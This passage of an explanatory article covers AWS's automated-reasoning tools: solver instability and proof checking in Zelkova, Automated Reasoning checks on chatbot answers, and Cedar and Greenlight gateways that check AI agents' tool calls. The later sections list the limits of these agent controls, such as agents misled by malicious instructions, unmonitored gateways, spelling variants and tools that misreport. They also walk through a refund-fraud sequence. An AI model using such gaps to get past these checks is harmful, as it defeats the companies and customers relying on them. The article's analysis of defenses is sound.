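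Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, a paper from a 2025 workshop, are more optimistic. They suspect that most of the instability that users meet today comes from engineering faults that developers can fix. They examined 11 queries on which Z3 behaved erratically and found a specific cause for every one:

- Six queries ran into bugs in Z3. Three repairs fixed all six, and Z3's developers adopted them.
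- Two needed a different setting. Z3 has 657 settings that users can change from the command line.
- Three came from users' mistaken expectations about how Z3 handles certain hints. Rewriting the queries solved the problem.

For three of the queries, every shuffled version had run past a 60-second limit, and after the repairs Z3 solved them all in under a second. In another case, the solving time depended heavily on a number in a redundant constraint, though the number should have made no difference. Z3 was converting the whole problem into individual bits and passing it to a simpler kind of solver. Changing one setting stopped this, and Z3 then answered instantly.

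The researchers studied only eleven queries, which they picked because they were puzzling or had come up in bug reports, and which came mostly from program verification, not access policies. Still, the disabled rewrite rule in cvc5 was a fault of just this kind. Rungta gives no similar explanation for cvc5's slowness on easy queries, which may be a real trade-off between two designs. To find the causes, the researchers also needed a few months of training and then several days of work per query. Other groups try to avoid the problem by simplifying queries, removing irrelevant parts or putting them into a standard form before the solver starts. A standard form would help with shuffled formulas in particular, since many versions of one formula would look alike by the time they reached the solver.

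### Checking the solver's answer

AWS needs solvers to be correct as well as fast, and solvers can be wrong. Zelkova runs a portfolio of solvers and takes the first answer without waiting for the others, so it will accept a wrong answer that arrives first. Each solver that AWS adds makes timeouts less likely but is one more program that has to be correct.

A SAT answer is easy to check because the solver supplies values for the variables, and another program can put them into the formula and test whether it is true.

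An UNSAT answer is a claim that no values work, so it comes with none to test. The solver can instead provide a proof, a list of small steps that a separate program can check, like the few lines of algebra that settled the earlier arithmetic problem. The checking program doesn't have to find the steps, only confirm that each follows from the ones before, so it can be much smaller than the solver and easier to trust.

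For Block Public Access, UNSAT results matter most for security, because if a solver wrongly returns UNSAT, AWS classifies a public bucket as private, and nobody may notice until an outsider reads the files. A wrong SAT result makes AWS block a harmless policy, and somebody will probably complain.

Rungta wanted all SMT solvers to produce proofs, and said in 2022 that they were far behind plain SAT solvers in this respect. The proofs have to be quick to produce and check, or they will cause the timeouts that AWS is trying to avoid. The programs that check them also have to be correct. She also wanted solver developers to routinely use fuzz testing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to expose errors.

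Adding cvc5 to the portfolio gave AWS a solver with better support for proofs, but cvc5 is the first to answer only some of the queries. In the 2024 test, NFA2SAT was first more often. AWS could run cvc5 afterwards to prove the same result, but by then the customer might already have saved the policy. To catch a wrong UNSAT in time, AWS would have to produce and check the proof within the same three seconds as the answer.

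## From access policies to AI outputs

Zelkova's solvers work on access policies, which customers write in a strict computer language. An AI system answers in ordinary language, so its answer has to be translated into logic before a solver can check it. At its re:Invent conference in December 2024, AWS announced Automated Reasoning checks, a product that translates a model's answer into logic and compares it with logical rules. The product is part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for applications that use language models. AWS presented it as "a similar approach" to the automated reasoning it already used for storage, identity and other services.

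### Rungta on rules and their cost

In an interview at the same conference, published by AIwire, Rungta described the models used in automated reasoning as "a set of declarative statements about what's true of the system", very different from a language model. She said the main cost was developing and testing these rules, rather than computing with them, because the work takes expertise in both logic and the subject the rules describe. She added that it is hard to know whether the rules are right for a complex system, or how they interact with their surroundings: "You don't have the rules of the entire world." She expected the cost to fall as language models became smaller and better tuned to particular fields.

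By December 2025, Rungta was talking about what AI agents should be allowed to do. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling other software. In a roundtable that MENA TECH published, she said that AWS had launched Cedar, a policy language, to give agents and other systems a "deterministic, machine-checkable way to define authorization". She added that such tools help only where people use them, since nothing stops a company from building an agent with improvised access rules. She wants organisations to refuse connections to agents and AI services that don't follow a sound authorization model, much as people learned to avoid websites without valid certificates.

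Other people at AWS have been more closely identified with Automated Reasoning checks than Rungta has. An article on the website of the company Kognitos calls the product the "brainchild" of Byron Cook, who founded the Automated Reasoning Group. The technical paper about the product lists 30 authors, including Cook but not Rungta. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), Cook describes the checks as a filter for hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. He is optimistic about combining logic with generative AI because language models make the logical tools much easier to use.

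### From a document to a verdict

The technical paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describes the process:

1. A customer uploads a document, such as an airline's refund policy.
2. A language model goes through it passage by passage and writes variables and logical rules. Software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing.
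3. People who know the subject can inspect the rules, test them on sample questions and correct them. This review is optional.
4. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises, which are the facts of the case, and a conclusion. An SMT solver checks whether the translations agree in meaning. By default, all three must.
5. The solver compares the premises and conclusion with the rules.

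In the last step, the solver looks for an exception, as Zelkova's solvers do. If the conclusion cannot be false under the rules and premises, the verdict is "Valid". If it cannot be true, the verdict is "Invalid". If it could be true or false, the verdict is "Satisfiable", and the solver supplies an example of each. Other verdicts cover premises that contradict the rules, translations that disagree, and text that the models could not translate.

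An and colleagues use an example to show the value of the solver. A park charges $37.50 in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors may also buy credits at 60 cents each and use each one as a dollar toward up to half of the price, but then the discount is at most 25%. The park adds 10% tax to whatever the visitor spends. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and a chatbot says no.

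Without credits the visit costs $35.75, so the chatbot seems to be right. The solver finds an exception:

- The price with the smaller discount and the fee is $38.125.
- Fifteen credits cost $9 and cover $15 of it, which leaves $23.125 to pay in cash.
- The visitor spends $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax.

The senior can get in with six cents to spare. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, had judged the chatbot's answer valid.

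### A correct proof about the wrong facts

The solver can only use the facts that the translation step gives it. Take an invented leave policy: "Employees may take parental leave after 12 months of service. Unpaid leave does not count as service." Suppose that the system extracts this rule:

mayTakeLeave if and only if serviceMonths ≥ 12

An employee who joined 14 months ago, and spent four of those months on unpaid leave, asks about parental leave. The chatbot says yes. This is wrong, because the employee has only ten months of service. But the language models translate the facts as "serviceMonths = 14", and the solver looks for an exception to the chatbot's answer:

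(mayTakeLeave if and only if serviceMonths ≥ 12) and serviceMonths = 14 and not mayTakeLeave

The solver returns UNSAT, so the verdict is "Valid". The solver worked correctly, since anyone with 14 months of service may take leave. If the translation had been "serviceMonths = 10", the verdict would have been "Invalid".

If only one of the three models wrote 14, the disagreement would prevent a "Valid" verdict. All three could easily make the same mistake, though, especially if the description of serviceMonths doesn't mention unpaid leave. A careful reviewer could reduce the risk by adding a second rule:

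serviceMonths = monthsSinceHiring − monthsOfUnpaidLeave

The language models would then only have to copy 14 and 4 from the question, and the solver would do the subtraction.

The rules themselves can also be wrong. When the AWS team tried the system on Ryanair's refund policy, it extracted a rule that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. The document later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to let board, and the system had turned these into separate rules that contradicted the general one. The solver exposed this contradiction. The policy also says that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay, which leaves unclear whether somebody who took the delayed flight qualifies. The solver could not settle that question, so a person has to decide what the policy means.

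*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), co-written by Clark Barrett of the cvc5 project, describes a way to catch bad translations. A language model translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a formal tool checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. The researchers tried this on Texas transport and wildlife law. On a separate measure of meaning, rules that failed the check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original as rules that passed. The method is useful because it doesn't need a correct translation to compare against. Passing is still only evidence of a correct translation, because a model that consistently reads "joined 14 months ago" as 14 months of service would also pass.

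### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS released the checks to all customers in August 2025. Its announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), does not define "up to 99%". The closest published measure is what An and colleagues call soundness, defined as one minus the share of all decisions in which the system wrongly approves an answer. This is weaker than soundness in logic, which allows no wrong approvals.

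They tested the system on 563 questions and answers about written policies, three times each, using rules that nobody had reviewed. With the default setting, the 1,689 decisions came out as follows:

| | Verdict "Valid" | Any other verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer was valid** | 169 | 962 |
| **Answer was not valid** | 10 | 548 |

The system wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of decisions that were right, was 42.4%. It approved only 14.9% of the valid answers, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong. By this definition of soundness, a checker that rejected every answer would score 100%, and one that approved every answer would still score 67%. If AWS's 99% refers to soundness, calling it "accuracy" is misleading.

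An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards caution. They defend the choice on the grounds that a chatbot that wrongly promises a customer a refund or an interest-free loan may do real harm, whereas the company can revise a rejected answer or pass it to staff. They also compared the AWS system with three language models acting as judges. The judges approved 366 valid answers, more than twice as many as the AWS system, but wrongly approved 30, compared with its ten. A bank may therefore have good reason to prefer the AWS system, provided it has enough staff to deal with the rejections.

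In the Ryanair case, human review raised the share of valid answers that the system approved from 25% to 45.5% on 62 test items, and cut wrong approvals from two to none. But only 18 of the items were not valid, so a system that wrongly approves one such answer in ten could still have made no errors on them. Feedback from the solver also helped chatbots improve their answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of "Valid" verdicts from 9% to 46%, although the system was grading answers rewritten to satisfy it.

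All these results come from AWS, and other researchers cannot repeat the main test exactly because AWS has not released its version of the data. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), an outside paper, cites the 99% figure from AWS's benchmarks. The AWS team also generated many of the test's wrong answers mechanically, for example by removing a condition from a correct answer, and notes that real chatbots may make other kinds of mistakes.

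Mike Miller, a director of product management at AWS, said in PYMNTS's *AWS Turns to Ancient Logic to Tackle Modern AI's Hallucinations* that each deployment of automated reasoning once took an "army" of specialists at least a year and now takes minutes. That may be true of a first draft, but in the experiments, reviewing the rules for one airline's refunds took several person-hours, and a 274-page document produced 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables. Language models have made writing rules much less work, but people still have to spend time on Rungta's question of how to know that the rules are right.

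### The differences from Zelkova

Both systems give formulas to SMT solvers, but they get those formulas in different ways:

| | Zelkova | Automated Reasoning checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Input** | A policy in AWS's policy language | A document and an answer in ordinary language |
| **Translation into logic** | Code that AWS engineers wrote and maintain | Language models, again for every answer |
| **Who supplies the rules** | The customer writes the policy, and AWS or the customer chooses the question | A language model extracts them, and the customer can correct them |
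| **What the solver proves** | Whether the policy allows any request of a given kind | Whether the translated answer follows from the extracted rules |
| **When there is no definite answer** | "Unknown", which S3 Block Public Access treats as public | A verdict other than "Valid", after which the customer's application can revise the answer or involve a person |

The biggest difference is in the translation into logic. An error in Zelkova's code affects every policy that uses the same feature, so engineers can find and fix it once. A language model may translate one employee's question correctly and misread the next employee's wording. AWS can also test its model of access control against the engine that makes the real decisions. A leave policy has no such engine, and the nearest equivalent is the human resources department, whose members may disagree about what the policy means.

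Both systems err on the side of caution when they have no proof, but this is a bigger drawback with chatbots. Zelkova answers nearly all questions in well under a second. Automated Reasoning checks took 5 to 15 seconds on average and, in the main test, failed to approve 85% of the valid answers.

### Checking what an agent may do

An agent's permissions are much closer to Zelkova's original subject. Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, makes the connection in *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up* (Knight, 2026). Asked about trust in agents, he said that customers' most important rules concern their data, and that customers need to be able to prove whether anyone can reach it.

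An agent acts by making tool calls, which are requests to other programs. Each request has a name, fields and values. Suppose an airline lets its agent give refunds of up to $500. The agent's request might be "issueRefund" with an amount of 400. Software can compare 400 with 500 without interpreting sentences, and the result is the same whether the agent is acting on the airline's instructions or on a fraudster's email.

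In December 2025, AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) announced a control of this kind for Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. The feature, Policy in AgentCore, intercepts each request at the gateway between the agent and its tools and checks it against policies written in Cedar before the agent can use the tool. The check runs outside the agent's own code, so the agent's reasoning cannot override it. AWS designed Cedar so that people can read the policies and automated reasoning can analyse them. The arrangement resembles how IAM divides work between the authorization engine and Zelkova.

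AWS has also used Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to prove that the Cedar policy language is correct, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*. This gives customers good reason to expect that Cedar will apply their policies as written, but it doesn't show whether $500 was the right limit.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes another system for checking tool calls. It distinguishes this from checking a model's reasoning, and notes that methods for checking reasoning depend on how well somebody has translated it into logic. Much of that translation is unnecessary when checking a tool call, but a company still has to translate its rules into logic when it writes them.

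### Greenlight and sequences of actions

A limit on each refund doesn't stop an agent from giving the same customer three refunds of $400. AWS Greenlight, released in preview on 1 December 2026, can consider an agent's earlier actions. A company describes its rules in plain language, and Greenlight turns them into logic. Before the rules take effect, a solver searches the possible sequences of tool calls for one that breaks a rule. A gateway then checks each call while the agent works. The agent cannot see or change the rules, and by default it can reach only the tools and network destinations the company has approved.

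In *A 'Doctor Strange' moment for AI?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, compares this to chess. An airline's agent can cancel, refund or change a ticket, as a chess piece can make certain moves. The airline adds the rule that no passenger may be left stranded. If the solver finds no sequence of moves that strands a passenger, it has proved that the agent cannot break the rule.

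Bice also argues for proof on the grounds that an agent that is right 99.9% of the time at each step would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. The arithmetic is right if mistakes at different steps are independent. But Greenlight prevents only the mistakes that break a rule. It would not stop the airline's agent from refunding $400 to the wrong passenger, because that amount is within the agent's limit.

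AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, went further in his conference keynote, saying that the logic proves "there is no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule (quoted in Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). He cited IAM Access Analyzer and S3 Block Public Access as earlier uses of the same techniques. If its model of the tools is accurate, a solver can support the claim about breaking rules, but not the one about misinterpretation, because Greenlight has to interpret a company's procedures, data and records of past agent behaviour to draft its rules.

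Frank Dickson, an analyst at Dickson Research, makes a similar point in *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), an article on the Chinese trade site CBINEWS. He considers it real progress that Greenlight examines the rules before they apply to an agent and finds permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous together. But many companies keep their policies in folders, in the memories of a few long-serving employees, or in unwritten exceptions. He says mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is the right one.

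Dickson praises AWS for stating the limits of the proofs in its documentation:

- The analysis assumes that tools report truthfully what they did. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof doesn't cover the error.
- Greenlight doesn't know who is a manager unless a rule or a tool call supplies that fact.
- A rule about one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling.
- A permission check covers the gateway that the customer names, and doesn't establish that the agent has no other gateway to use.
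- Some questions produce no conclusion.

The assumption about tools matters even in Bice's own example. If the booking system reports a new seat as confirmed when it isn't, the passenger is stranded although the agent followed every rule.

Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director at Infotech, also sees the advantage of a checkpoint outside the agent, because it can stop a forbidden action even after a malicious instruction has misled the agent. But the checkpoint works only if every relevant action passes through it, and only for rules that are precise enough. It can enforce a finance department's refund limit, but not an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers. The security, legal and finance departments also have to agree on the rules first. AWS says that developers need no expertise in automated reasoning, but Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go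 At AI Agent Governance* that Garman told consulting firms at the same conference that customers "need your help" to put the tools into practice.

Bellamkonda would ask AWS what happens when an agent tries something for which nobody wrote a rule. Greenlight partly addresses this by blocking, by default, any tool the company has not approved. It is harder to guard against an agent using an approved tool in a way nobody foresaw. An airline might let its agent change passengers' email addresses and send refund vouchers by email, and only later realise that a fraudster could have the agent change a passenger's address and then send a voucher to the new one. Greenlight's search for dangerous combinations might find this sequence before the agent starts work, but the airline would still have to recognise it as dangerous and write a rule against it.
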